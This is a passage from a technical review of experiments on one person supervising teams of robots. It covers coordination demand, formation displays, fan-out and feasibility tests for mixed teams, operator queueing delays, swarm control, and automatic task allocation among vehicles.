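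Within the unlike pair, the CDs of the two robots did not differ significantly (p = 0.79), which surprised Wang and Lewis. They attribute this to the strategies they observed. Some participants gave both robots new waypoints whenever the box needed correcting, which made the CDs similar. Some held back the faster three-wheeled robot by giving it short paths, so it needed more visits, which raised its partner's CD. Others gave both robots paths of equal length, so the slower four-wheeled robot lagged behind and needed the extra visits, which lowered its CD. Averaged over 14 people, these opposite effects largely cancelled out. Because the CD of one robot in an unlike pair depends heavily on the operator's habits, TAD is the safer figure for comparing pairs.

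### Watching robots that keep in step

In 2004, Kaminka and Elmaliach tested tasks in which the operator had much less synchronising to do. They used real robots, Sony's four-legged AIBOs, which have a camera in the head. In the pushing task, two AIBOs moved a light bar across the floor. The operator drove one, and the other tried to keep level by watching a coloured mark on the bar. The formation task used the triangle described earlier, in which the operator drives the leader and the two followers try to hold their distance and angle to it. The operator could see the robots only through their cameras and sensors. An operator who turned too sharply or drove too fast could leave the other robots behind.

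Kaminka and Elmaliach's display for these tasks shows each robot as a coloured dot. In the formation task, the leader's dot stays still. A follower's dot moves sideways as its angle to the leader changes, and up or down as its distance changes, so the operator can tell whether the follower is lagging or the leader has turned away from it. In the pushing task, the dots sit side by side, and a difference in height means that one robot is pushing faster than the other. The software uses smoothed readings from the robots' own sensors, so it doesn't need an overhead camera. A later version enlarges a follower's dot when the robot begins to lose sight of the leader, and a dashed line marks the distance at which this is likely.

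In the first tests, seven operators pushed the bar and nine led the formation. Kaminka and Elmaliach excluded one of the nine, whose failure rate was about ten times that of the others. In both tasks, operators kept the robots better coordinated with the display than with camera pictures alone. *Robust Multi-Robot Formations under Human Supervision and Control* (Elmaliach and Kaminka, 2008) reports larger tests, with 19 operators pushing and 25 leading the formation. The master's thesis behind those tests, *Single-Operator Control of Multi-Robot Teams* (Elmaliah, 2004), gives further measurements.

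In the larger pushing test, the bar stayed straighter when operators had the display, and they did at least as well with the display alone as with the display and cameras together. Results also varied less between operators when they had the display. The standard deviation was 7.11 with cameras only, 0.93 with both and 0.79 with the display only. Operators with cameras only were the fastest, although the timings are rough. Elmaliach and Kaminka think these operators pushed as fast as they could because they couldn't tell whether the robots were level.

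The experimenters counted how often a follower temporarily lost track of the leader on each of the formation test's three courses. For each course, the table compares the best arrangement with the three robots' cameras alone.

| Course | Best arrangement | Fewer losses of the leader | Shorter time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Leader's camera and display | Yes (p < 0.011) | Yes (p < 0.015) |
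| One obstacle | Leader's camera and display | Yes (p < 0.04) | Yes (p < 0.02) |
| Two obstacles | All three cameras and display | Yes (p < 0.014) | No clear difference (p = 0.48) |

Losses per second also fell, so shorter runs do not fully explain the improvement. The best choice of cameras to show alongside the display is less certain. In the 2004 test, all three cameras worked best on the open floor, and the leader's camera alone worked best with one obstacle. Elmaliach and Kaminka suggest that operators on the hardest course used the followers' cameras to watch obstacles the leader had already passed.

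On the open floor, the standard deviation across operators in the number of losses was 319 with the three cameras alone and 6.6 with the leader's camera and the display. The larger figure suggests that a few operators lost their followers repeatedly, and they may account for much of the difference in the averages. The t-tests in the table are less reliable for counts this uneven. Still, an organisation that cannot choose its operators might value a display mainly for preventing the worst performances.

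A follower could also lose the leader permanently, which happened less often with the display. According to Elmaliah, the experimenter then moved the robot by hand until it found the leader again, but according to the 2008 article, the operator steered it back. If the experimenter did it, the completion times leave out an awkward and perhaps lengthy part of the operator's job.

Elmaliah also looked for signs that the display overloaded operators who were already watching three cameras. In a sample of seven operators on the one-obstacle course, robots hit the obstacle more often with the display and all the cameras than with the cameras alone, and Elmaliah attributes this to information overload. But the 2008 article reports only one collision on that course in the whole sample, and one collision is too few to support any explanation.

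Two later experiments also gave operators a summary of the group's state. In one, *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014), players of an online game pushed an object with 100 simulated robots that all obeyed the same arrow keys. Players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread finished faster than players who saw every robot. Players who saw an outline around the outermost robots were slowest, because a single robot caught behind an obstacle stretched the outline until it was useless for controlling the swarm.

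*Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025) tested feedback through touch instead of a picture. Twenty participants used a hand controller to steer a group of simulated drones that kept themselves connected to one another. The controller pushed back in proportion to the forces holding the group together. When participants steered the group through one leading drone, this feedback shortened their completion times. When they pulled several drones along with a virtual anchor point, they rated control as more effective with feedback but were not significantly faster. Bernard tested the two steering methods in separate scenarios, so the results cannot show which is better. The experiment compared feedback with no feedback and did not compare team sizes.

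### Finding a stuck robot

An AIBO's camera cannot show its back legs, so when one gets stuck, another robot may have to find it and show the operator the cause. With ordinary teleoperation, the operator would steer one robot at a time, but Kaminka and Elmaliach had the otherwise idle team-mates search as well. These robots first go to where the stuck robot would be if it had stopped in its place in the formation, and if it isn't there, they search outwards in a spiral. The operator watches their cameras and can take over either robot at any time while the other continues to search.

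The experimenters disabled the right-hand follower and placed it in one of three positions, meant to be easy, medium and hard for the robots to predict. The search ended when a robot came within 35 centimetres of it. In the 2004 test, with eight operators, the robots searching by themselves took 32.2 seconds for the supposedly easy position and only 22.66 seconds for the medium one. Kaminka and Elmaliach concluded that they had misjudged which position was easier for the robots to predict. The joint search was faster than teleoperation in these two positions and slightly slower in the hard one.

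In the larger test, the joint search had the shortest average time, or tied for it, in every position. It was significantly faster than teleoperation only in the hard position (p = 0.019, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 in the others). Its lead over the robots alone was very clear in the medium and hard positions, but it had no lead in the easy one. The thesis reports 21 operators and the 2008 article reports 25, although their results are almost identical.

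In the joint search, the robots turned at once towards where they expected their team-mate to be, so the operator usually spotted it on one of the cameras sooner than by steering a robot round to look for it. Once the operator had seen it, steering was quicker than letting the robots walk on their own, because they walked at a cautious, constant speed. If either the operator's guess or the robots' prediction was poor, the other could make up for it.

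Much of the benefit depended on how quickly the operator could take over. In a comparison group of nine, operators had to switch off a robot's search behaviour manually before steering it, and meanwhile the robot could walk on and turn away from what the operator had just seen. Manual switching added 3.9, 2.8 and 9.0 seconds to the joint search in the three positions. Combining these differences with the ratios that Elmaliach and Kaminka report gives joint search times of about 19, 19 and 23 seconds with quick switching. The added delay was not statistically significant for this type of search because the comparison group had so few operators.

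Recoveries of this length would soon limit how many formations one person could supervise. As a rough example, if an operator supervised three triangles and each stopped once every two minutes, finding the stuck robots at 20 seconds per search would take half of the operator's time, before any work to free them. Reducing the number of stoppages would help as much as speeding up the searches.

Some stoppages happen because the followers cannot look in two directions at once. An AIBO's camera and range sensor are both in its head, so a follower watching the leader may walk into an obstacle. Elmaliach and Kaminka had followers watch the leader until they were in position, then look around for a fixed period while the leader sent its movements by radio. In 25 simulated runs of each method, the followers missed far fewer obstacles when they alternated. The improvement with real robots was less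 certain (p = 0.07). No operators took part in these trials, so the effect on operators' attention is unknown.

### One order for the whole team

An operator who synchronises robots pushing an object may have to give many commands. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019) had ten novices move an object across a floor with up to four real robots, using a tablet that overlaid virtual copies on the camera picture. When users could move only the individual robots, they needed a median of 52 interactions (range 8 to 118). When they could also drag a copy of the object to its destination and leave the pushing to the software, the median fell to one and the maximum to eight. Users also reported a lower mental load.

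Most of the operator's commands were corrections, as the box-pushing example in the theory of command complexity would suggest. The median was 52 commands, but four would have been enough if each of the four robots had needed only a destination. The figures count interactions, not seconds, so they cannot be converted into CD. The software also had the advantage of a ten-camera tracking system that located every robot and object, which a field team would seldom have.

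Under group control, the software could coordinate the robots within a team, but the operator still had to move robots from one team to the other. In another test, Patel and colleagues gave the software five robots and two objects, with only one robot assigned to the second object. In most of the ten trials, that object did not move until a person reassigned robots to it, at a median of 172 seconds.

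*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics* (Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent comparison for formations, a pilot study from the US Military Academy with 22 cadets, staff and faculty. Each participant took four simulated robots across a flat field in a wedge, stopping at three lines to radio for permission to continue. In one condition, participants placed a waypoint for every robot at every line. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line for the team, and three robots followed a leader in formation. Every 30 seconds, a researcher asked a yes-or-no question to test situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what may happen next.

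| Measure (average) | A waypoint for each robot | One waypoint for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints required | 12 | 3 |
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 (built in) |
| Situation awareness, correct answers | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Time to finish | 4.05 min | 4.32 min |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Participants earned a point for each robot in its proper place at each line and lost points for collisions and near misses. With individual waypoints, six of the 22 got a perfect score, eight had at least one near miss and four had a collision. The score of 12 under group control doesn't measure operators' performance, because the software kept the wedge for everyone. The score of 9.45 with individual waypoints is more useful. Most people made mistakes when they had to arrange four robots themselves, even on flat ground, in a straight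 line and with no enemy or obstacles.

The difference in situation awareness was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but small. A four-minute run leaves time for about eight questions, so five percentage points is less than half a question per person. The difference may mean that arranging the wedge took attention away from the surroundings. But the interface changed along with the control mode. Participants placed individual waypoints in pMarineViewer, a program for monitoring and controlling robots, and group waypoints in ATAK, a military mapping application, before watching the run in pMarineViewer. Under group control they therefore planned before the robots set off, while under individual control they planned again at every line. The gain could come from the timing of the planning or from the map as much as from the robots' coordination. Repeating the study with both control modes in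 one program would remove that doubt.

Group control may still save effort, even though the experiment found no clear difference in time or workload. Aldridge and colleagues had calculated that they needed 36 participants but recruited fewer because this was a pilot. Participants also reported very low workload in both conditions, which left little room for group control to reduce it. Aldridge and colleagues expect larger differences in a more complex mission. They also wonder whether measuring workload during each run, rather than only afterwards, would have detected a difference.

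### Does the work grow faster than the team?

These experiments are most useful for showing whether the operator's attention goes to correcting a partner, checking a formation, finding a stuck robot or placing waypoints, and how much a display or a group command reduces each kind of work. Apart from the online game, none of them compared teams of different sizes on the same task, so they cannot show how that work grows with team size. Combining their results into a curve would not help, because Wang and Lewis's two robots, the triangle of AIBOs and the wedge of four differ in task, controls and measures, and any trend could come from those differences.

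An online game by Becker and colleagues, which recorded more than 11,000 sessions, comes closest to testing team size. In one task, players pushed a large hexagonal object through an S-shaped maze with 1 to 500 robots. They finished fastest with about 130. But every robot obeyed the same command, so adding robots did not add commands. Becker and colleagues also held the swarm's total area and total force constant, so larger swarms had smaller and weaker robots. They suggest that the best number may depend on the relative sizes of the robots, the obstacles and the object. The result therefore concerns pushing and does not show how many robots an operator can attend to.

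In another, more relevant task in the game, players had to arrange between one and ten robots in a set pattern, again with one command for all of them. Because moving one robot into place moved the others too, players had to use a square obstacle to change the robots' positions relative to one another. Each robot thus depended on all the others, which is the case where the earlier worked example predicts the steepest growth, but completion time rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

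That is some evidence against a steep curve, but the design probably made the curve look flatter than it was. The game recorded only successful attempts. It assigned team sizes evenly, yet the number of successes fell steadily as teams grew, so the slowest or most confused players with large teams may be missing from the data. The patterns also varied in difficulty. The same sequence of moves solved the task for one robot and for two, and another sequence solved it for three and for four, while every pattern from five robots upwards had a hole in the middle. Becker and colleagues acknowledge all these flaws. Players also worked on the pattern continuously until they finished, so the game measured how long a job took, not the share of an operator's time that a running team requires. There is still only theory on how fast the work grows when an operator commands vehicles individually and must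 keep them in step.

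## Experiments on cooperative search and mixed teams

Vehicles that push a box or hold a formation together must coordinate continuously. A search usually needs only loose cooperation, such as keeping two vehicles out of the same street, and it often combines vehicles with different abilities. Vehicles of different types do not necessarily depend on each other. One operator might supervise an aircraft that photographs a coastline and a boat that guards a harbour, and neither would slow down if the other stopped. A mixed team can still be harder to supervise than a uniform one, even when its vehicles never cooperate, because the operator has to switch between different controls and different kinds of task.

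### A test for mixed teams of independent vehicles

Fan-out gives a single limit for identical vehicles. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues instead test whether one operator can manage a particular set of vehicles, each with its own interaction time (IT) and neglect time (NT). The team is feasible if every vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the operator to visit all the others. For every vehicle i,

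NTᵢ ≥ the sum of ITⱼ over all other vehicles j.

For n identical vehicles, this becomes NT ≥ (n − 1) × IT, which is the fan-out limit in another form.

Suppose a ground robot and a camera aircraft both need visits of 10 seconds, but the ground robot can go only 30 seconds without attention and the aircraft 120. An operator could manage 13 of these aircraft or four of these ground robots. A team of one ground robot and three aircraft passes the test, because visiting the three aircraft takes 30 seconds, exactly as long as the ground robot can wait. A fourth aircraft would raise the total to 40 seconds, and the team would fail. Including one ground robot therefore cuts the limit from 13 vehicles to four.

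The test is stricter than necessary here because it assumes that the operator visits every vehicle equally often. An operator who returned to the ground robot after every three aircraft could supervise a team of ten, serving the nine aircraft in turn and reaching each once every two minutes. A team that passes the test should be manageable if the times are reliable, but a team that fails may also be manageable when neglect times differ widely.

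Crandall and colleagues call robots independent only if no robot's performance depends on another's and no robot can do another's job. An experiment in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) shows why the second condition matters. Twenty-three people guided three simulated robots to a series of goals, and any robot could go to any goal. Some robots needed direct steering, while others found their own way to a region the operator chose. The researchers predicted how long each combination would take, assuming that operators would attend to the robots in turn.

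In the most complex environment, robots that needed direct steering could not go unattended for long enough to make this possible. Yet teams with two or three of them did better than predicted. Operators spread the robots out, guided whichever was near a goal, and ignored goals far from any robot. Goodrich and colleagues compare this to a "zone defense" in sport. It worked because the robots were interchangeable, so one could sit idle while another did its work. In a mixed team, an operator can make such substitutions only among vehicles with the right equipment.

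### When each type needs the other

When vehicles depend on each other, the times that go into the feasibility test change. If three of the ground robots and three of the aircraft from the example are independent, the operator can spend 30 of every 40 seconds on the ground robots and the remaining 10 on one aircraft, taking the aircraft in turn so that each gets attention every two minutes. If each ground robot may enter only areas that its own aircraft has just photographed, the aircraft needs a new instruction whenever the ground robot does. Each pair then takes 20 of every 40 seconds, so the operator can manage two pairs instead of three.

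One experiment tried out the mixed-team version of coordination demand (CD), the share of a robot's neglect time that the operator spends on its partners, in a search with six robots. Nineteen people with no experience of controlling robots spent 15 minutes searching each of three simulated buildings. The buildings were mazes of desks, cabinets and bricks, with ten victims in each. Three explorer robots carried laser scanners and drew the map, while three inspector robots carried only cameras. The inspectors depended on the explorers, because the operator could record a victim only by finding it with an inspector's camera in a place that an explorer had already mapped. Operators could steer the robots directly or give them waypoints.

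Each participant worked under three arrangements, in an order that varied between participants. In one, the explorers' scanners had a range of 20 metres, which gave the inspectors a wide area to search. In another, the range was only 5 metres, so the two types had to stay closer together. In the last, the range was also 5 metres, but each explorer automatically followed its own inspector and mapped the ground around it. The experimenters expected operators to find more victims when coordination demand was lower.

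| Measure | 20 m scanners compared with 5 m | Automatic pairs compared with 5 m and no pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | More (p = 0.004) | Possibly more (p = 0.07) |
| Area explored | More (p = 0.007) | No clear difference |
| Explorers' CD | Higher (p = 0.023) | Not reported |
| Inspectors' CD | No clear difference (p = 0.88) | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Time spent controlling robots | Probably more (p = 0.054) | Less (p = 0.003) |

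Two participants failed to do the task properly, one because she thought she should mark robots instead of victims. The experimenters excluded both from the results for victims and area but, judging by the reported statistics, kept them in the results for CD and control time. The two halves of the table therefore cover slightly different groups of participants.

The longer range raised coordination demand and the number of victims found, contrary to the experimenters' expectation. A scanner covering a half-circle with a radius of 20 metres takes in 16 times the area of one with a radius of 5 metres, although walls reduce the difference indoors. One visit to an explorer could therefore reveal enough ground for several visits to inspectors. Since the CD formula counts all time spent on the other type as coordination, these visits raised the explorers' CD even when the operator was only looking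 for victims. The extra demand came largely from having more ground to search, and shortening the scanners' range to reduce it would be a mistake.

The experimenters noticed that participants quickly learned to use the two types together but needed time to work out a good search strategy. This would help explain why CD was unrelated to the number of victims found.

### What automatic pairing achieved

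The drop in the inspectors' CD under automatic pairing is not very impressive despite its low p-value, because a large drop was almost certain as long as the following software worked. An inspector's CD rises when the operator spends time on explorers, and explorers that follow automatically need very little of that time. The reduction in total control time is better evidence, because it shows that operators did not simply spend the saved time steering the inspectors.

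The gain in victims found is uncertain. The experiment's published summary states that automating cooperation improved performance, but a p-value of 0.07 from 17 people leaves a fair chance that the difference was luck. A small sample can also hide a real gain. Twelve of the 19 participants said that pairing improved their performance, five said it made no difference and two said it made things worse.

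Pairing could also help only to a limited extent, because the inspectors still needed routes and the operator still had to study their pictures. With 5-metre scanners and no pairing, operators visited inspectors 1.9 times for every visit to an explorer, so about a third of visits were to explorers. If all visits took equally long, eliminating the explorer visits would let an operator make about 50% more inspector visits. At best, the operator would then find about 50% more victims, and only if the operator's time was what limited the search.

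The experiment did not test pairing with 20-metre scanners. Pairing might have helped less there, because an explorer with a long scanning range can stay put while its partner moves about. It might even have been a hindrance if it made the explorer follow its partner instead of mapping elsewhere.

Another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues illustrates how making each robot more capable on its own differs from automating cooperation. Eleven people directed three robots that had to tag three wandering opponents, and a tag required two robots to be close to the opponent at once. A game of Tetris interrupted the operators at random intervals, and during it they could neither watch nor direct the robots. Abilities such as following an opponent or getting free of an obstacle tended to increase how often at least one robot was in contact with an opponent, but good individual performance did not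 necessarily lead to good team performance. A designer who measured only contacts might overestimate how much an operator could safely neglect the team.

### How many robots of each type

With 20-metre scanners, operators visited inspectors 2.31 times for every visit to an explorer, and 1.9 times with 5-metre scanners (p = 0.042). Based on this ratio, the experimenters suggest that teams may need two inspectors per explorer. The tested teams had equal numbers of each type, so each inspector received about twice as many visits as each explorer, and the suggested mix would make visits per vehicle roughly equal.

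However, the number of robots an operator can keep in use also depends on how long each robot works between instructions. Suppose an explorer needs one 10-second instruction to map an area, and inspectors need two 15-second instructions to search it. Each area then takes 40 seconds of the operator's time, so the operator can handle 1.5 areas a minute. If an explorer works for 80 seconds after each instruction, 1.5 instructions a minute will keep two explorers busy. If an inspector works for 60 seconds, three instructions a minute will keep three inspectors busy. The right team is therefore two explorers and three inspectors, even though the operator instructs inspectors twice as often as explorers. A sixth robot would only wait for instructions. If inspectors also worked for 80 seconds, the right number of them would be four.

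Some participants already had more inspectors than they could use. One ignored two of the three throughout a session and would hardly have benefited from three more. The ratio also changed with the scanner's range, so it applies to a particular set of robots, not to mapping and camera robots in general. Comparing a team of three explorers and three inspectors with one of two explorers and four inspectors would test the suggestion without changing team size.

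### Searches with four, eight and twelve robots

The explorer and inspector study always used six robots, but Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) varied the team size in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*. Operators controlled four, eight or twelve robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Performance improved from four robots to eight, then got worse from eight to twelve. Workload rose with each increase in team size, and performance per robot fell.

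Because the whole team achieved less with twelve robots than with eight, each robot contributed on average less than two-thirds as much. The fan-out model would predict a plateau instead, since an operator with no time to spare could park the four extra robots and do as well as before. The decline means that the extra robots hindered the search. An operator with more robots has more pictures to watch and more robots to choose from when giving the next instruction, and robots in a shared building may cover the same ground or block one another's way. The comparison does not separate these causes, so it does not measure how much the robots' dependence on one another reduced performance.

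Velagapudi and colleagues consider their results consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of eight to twelve robots under direct control. They tested only three team sizes, so the results are also consistent with a lower limit. If performance rises to a single peak and then falls, the peak could be anywhere between four and twelve robots, and a team of six might have done better than a team of eight.

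*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports the same rise and fall for the full task. The two accounts are so alike that they may rest on the same sessions, so counting them as independent confirmation would be unwise. Lee and colleagues also divided the search into exploring the building and spotting victims, to find out which part software should take over as teams grow. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) concludes that software should take over navigation. It recommends automating the control and coordination of the robots and leaving people to search for and identify targets.

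The earlier study with 24 robots fits this advice, because its two operators left half of the robots largely unused when they had to plot every route. Automatic pairing in the six-robot search followed the advice only partly, because the operator no longer had to navigate the explorers but still had to navigate the inspectors.

Another way to relieve operators is to let them examine images when they have time. *Potential scaling effects for asynchronous video in multirobot search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2008) compared live video with panoramas that operators could view later. Operators using panoramas switched between robots less. This brought no clear advantage with four robots, perhaps because the task was too easy, but performance declined markedly with twelve robots on live video, which suggested that panoramas might help larger teams. Panoramas could also make explorers and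 inspectors less dependent on each other, because a camera robot could photograph a whole room and move on, and the operator could look for victims later.

### The cost of switching between types

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, studied mixed teams in which no vehicle depended on another. They simulated both the operator and the vehicles. The simulated operator normally spent 10 seconds on each visit to a vehicle, but longer when the vehicle or its task differed from the previous one, to represent the time a person needs to readjust.

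Nehme and Cummings compared four teams of three vehicles. The last two columns of the table follow from the neglect and interaction times, assuming no vehicle has to wait and switching takes no time.

| Team | Neglect times | Requests per minute | Share of time the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three aircraft taking pictures | 60, 60 and 60 s | 2.6 | 43% |
| A boat and two aircraft taking pictures | 30, 60 and 60 s | 3.2 | 54% |
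| Two aircraft taking pictures and one relaying messages | 60, 60 and 120 s | 2.2 | 36% |
| A boat and an aircraft taking pictures, and an aircraft relaying messages | 30, 60 and 120 s | 2.8 | 47% |

All four teams pass Crandall and colleagues' feasibility test, since even the boat's 30 seconds allow two 10-second visits, but their simulated performance differed. The team with a boat and two picture-taking aircraft performed worse than the uniform team and kept the operator busier. The team with a relay aircraft did about as well as the uniform team when the operator visited vehicles on schedule, and better when the operator visited them early. In that case, the lighter load made up for the time lost in switching.

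The team with three different combinations of vehicle and task also did worse than the uniform team. Nehme and Cummings offer switching as one explanation because, they say, both teams had an average neglect time of 60 seconds. But neglect times of 30, 60 and 120 seconds average 70, and the mixed team still makes about 10% more requests than the uniform one. A vehicle that needs frequent attention adds more work than a vehicle that needs little attention saves. Two vehicles with neglect times of 30 and 90 seconds make 22% more requests than two with 60 seconds each, although the averages are the same. Part of the mixed team's poorer performance would therefore remain even if switching took no time.

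The switching cost was an assumed value, so the results show its effects in the simulation, not its size for real operators. Performance was also strongly negatively correlated with how busy the operator was (−0.90), but this was partly built into the simulation, which deducted points whenever the operator's workload moved away from 50%, to represent poorer judgement and awareness.

Experiments with people could check two results from the simulation. Visiting vehicles before they needed attention kept the operator busier in every team and usually lowered performance. Serving the most important vehicle first, instead of serving vehicles in the order they asked for attention, made the operator slightly busier and brought no significant improvement. In a team of three, at most two vehicles can be ahead of the important one, so a priority rule might matter more in a larger team.

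### Switching and dependence together

An operator can often spend less time switching by handling similar vehicles one after another. This is harder when vehicles of different types depend on each other. Suppose three mapping robots and three camera robots each need a 10-second visit, and switching between types takes another 3 seconds. An operator who visits all the mapping robots and then all the camera robots switches type twice in each round, so the round takes 66 seconds. If each camera robot needs a visit straight after its mapping partner, the operator switches type six times, and the round takes 78 seconds for the same number of visits.

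Nehme and Cummings describe how operators mentally group vehicles to make a team easier to manage, for example into those on the coast and those inland. When mapping robots are paired with camera robots, grouping them by type saves switching time but leaves a camera robot waiting while the operator works through the other mapping robots. Grouping by pair avoids the wait but requires more switches. Showing both robots in a pair and their shared area on one screen might make those switches quicker. Software that let the mapping robot follow its partner would make most of them unnecessary.

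Separating the effect of mixing vehicle types from the effect of dependence between vehicles requires four teams: similar and mixed vehicles, each with and without dependence. Wang and Lewis compared like and unlike pairs of dependent robots in a box-pushing study, and Nehme and Cummings simulated like and unlike vehicles without dependence. Combining the two comparisons would not separate the effects, because pushing a box and supervising aircraft differ in too many other ways. An experiment would need to use the same vehicles throughout and change only whether they depended on each other, perhaps by letting the inspectors record victims with or without an explorer's map.

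### Waiting for the operator

Fan-out assumes that the operator attends to each vehicle as soon as it needs help. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, sets out a revision by Cummings and Mitchell that adds two delays to the interaction time. One is the time a vehicle spends in a queue while the operator is busy elsewhere (WTQ), and the other is the time before the operator notices that it needs help (WTSA):

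fan-out = 1 + NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA).

With a neglect time of 50 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, the original formula gives six vehicles. If a vehicle also waits 5 seconds in a queue and 10 seconds for the operator to notice it, the revised formula gives three. Nehme cites work by Cummings and Mitchell in which the operator's failure to notice vehicles could account for the largest part of the waiting. He considers the formula suitable only for rough estimates.

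Mixed teams can have longer queues even when the operator is no busier. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues, 2008) checked a simulation of one operator with a mixed team against an experiment, then used the simulation to predict how other teams would perform. Nehme's thesis tested such a simulation on data from people who supervised simulated vehicles online. It predicted that, in future designs, average waiting times would grow longer once differences in the length of visits exceeded 40%.

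A standard result from queueing theory helps to explain this effect. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × s × (1 + c²) / 2,

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, s is the average length of a visit, and c is the standard deviation of visit lengths divided by their average. Suppose the operator is busy 60% of the time and every visit takes 10 seconds. The average wait is 7.5 seconds. If half of the visits take 4 seconds and the other half 16, the operator is just as busy but the average wait rises to 10.2 seconds, because some vehicles get stuck behind a long visit. The formula assumes a large number of vehicles and overstates the wait for a small team, where a vehicle already in the queue cannot make another request.

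Nehme used the simulation to look for designs that would shorten waits without changing the vehicles' mission. Some reduced average waits by 30% in the simulation, and further experiments confirmed the predicted benefit of a few designs.

Waits also waste more robot time when vehicles depend on one another. If a camera robot waits 15 seconds for help and its mapping partner cannot continue without it, the team loses 30 seconds of robot time instead of 15.

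## Experiments in which the robots coordinate themselves

Software that coordinates the vehicles could take over the extra work that arises when they depend on each other, so the operator would supervise one team instead of several vehicles. In the six-robot search, automatically pairing explorers with inspectors reduced control time but may not have helped operators find more victims. Experimenters have so far run only parts of the full test proposed earlier, which would vary both the team's size and who coordinates it.

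### Sharing out a search

Wang, Lewis and Scerri tested automatic coordination with three simulated robots in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006). Fourteen people used the robots to search two simulated damaged buildings for victims, with 20 minutes for each building. Each robot had a camera with a narrow view and a laser scanner that added to a shared map. In manual mode, a robot stopped after carrying out its instructions. In automatic mode, a program for each robot used the scanner readings to choose places to explore and planned routes to them. The programs, part of a teamwork system named Machinetta, also exchanged destinations and routes so that the robots would not explore the same ground twice. Operators could take over a robot at any time, and it went back to exploring afterwards.

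In automatic mode, participants explored more of the building (p = 0.002) and found more victims (p = 0.044). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check only for an improvement. A two-tailed test, which also checks for a decline, would give a p-value of about 0.09 for victims found, so the evidence for that improvement is modest.

Coordination may explain little of the improvement, because a robot that keeps exploring covers more ground than one that stops and waits, even if it never communicates with the others. Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the results to coordination alone, since the robots also planned their paths automatically. Sharing plans did little more than prevent duplicated effort, and with three robots on a shared map, operators could probably have prevented most of that themselves. A third mode, in which the robots explored on their own without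 sharing plans, would have separated the two effects.

Operators also spent about as long controlling robots in automatic mode as in manual mode, but they switched between robots more often (p = 0.027) and steered less on each visit. Participants who switched more often found more victims, and differences in switching accounted for about 48% of the variation in victims found. Wang and colleagues suggest that a moving camera soon passes a place where a victim might lie, so an operator who checks each robot often misses fewer of them. Another possible explanation is that skilled operators are quicker at everything. In either case, operators used the automation to search more thoroughly, and the experiment does not show that they could have supervised a fourth robot.

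Participants also differed in how often they changed the robots' plans. Six said that they trusted the automation and changed its plans only when they had time to spare. Five changed about half of the plans, and three changed more. The six who trusted it found more victims (p = 0.05), but they also reported being better at using the interface, so their trust may not have been the cause.

### Selecting robots or placing beacons

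A swarm's members coordinate by following simple rules, such as keeping a certain distance from their neighbours. The operator influences where they go and which rule they follow, rather than assigning them tasks. Sycara and Lewis describe a 2012 experiment that they ran with Kolling and Nunnally to compare two ways of influencing a swarm. Thirty-two participants guided a simulated swarm that had to collect information appearing at random places.

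With selection, the operator draws a rectangle around some robots and gives them an instruction, such as to move in a certain direction, spread out or wander at random. The instruction applies to those robots wherever they go. With beacons, the operator places a marker on the map, sets its range and attaches an instruction. Robots within range follow the instruction, including any that arrive later. A beacon therefore keeps working while the operator attends to something else, but it may divert passing robots that the operator wanted to leave alone.

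The experimenters compared both methods with a program that controlled the robots without an operator. The robots wandered at random unless they were close enough to a source to collect information. The program did better than the operators on open ground. As the experimenters added obstacles, walls and hallways, its performance fell more than the operators' did, and in the more complex environments operators using selection did better than the program.

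The likely reason is that random wandering already suits open ground. If information can appear anywhere, the robots should be spread out, and an operator who gathers or redirects them may only disturb a good arrangement. Walls can trap wandering robots in one room while another stays empty. An operator who sees this on the map can send a group through the doorway, which is easier with selection because the operator moves a chosen group once. A program that could recognise rooms and doorways might have removed the operators' advantage, so the result shows only that operators can help a simple program.

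Participants mainly told the robots to wander randomly or move toward a point, and somewhat less often to spread out. They rarely told them to stop, meet or move away. A small set of instructions may therefore be enough for novices in this kind of task. The results also complicate the idea of a span of control, because on open ground the swarm would have collected more without the operators, even though they were able to direct it.

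### Supervising an automatic scheduler

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Aurora Flight Sciences built OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), a system in which vehicles divide up more varied work. UxVs are uncrewed vehicles of any type. Their mission is to search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

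Cummings, How and colleagues explain the method in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011). The vehicles hold a continual auction. Each one picks the tasks that would add most value to its own plan, and its bid for each task is the value that task would add. Neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, the highest bidder gets the task, and the others choose again until no two vehicles claim the same one. If visiting a target would add 8 points to a helicopter's plan and 5 to an aeroplane's, the helicopter gets the task. Neither needs to know where the other is going. The auction takes less than a second with four vehicles and ten tasks.

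The vehicles also exchange their planned paths every second. A vehicle gains nothing for searching ground that another is about to see, so they tend to spread out. The software decides when each vehicle should refuel and when it should return to a target it has already found.

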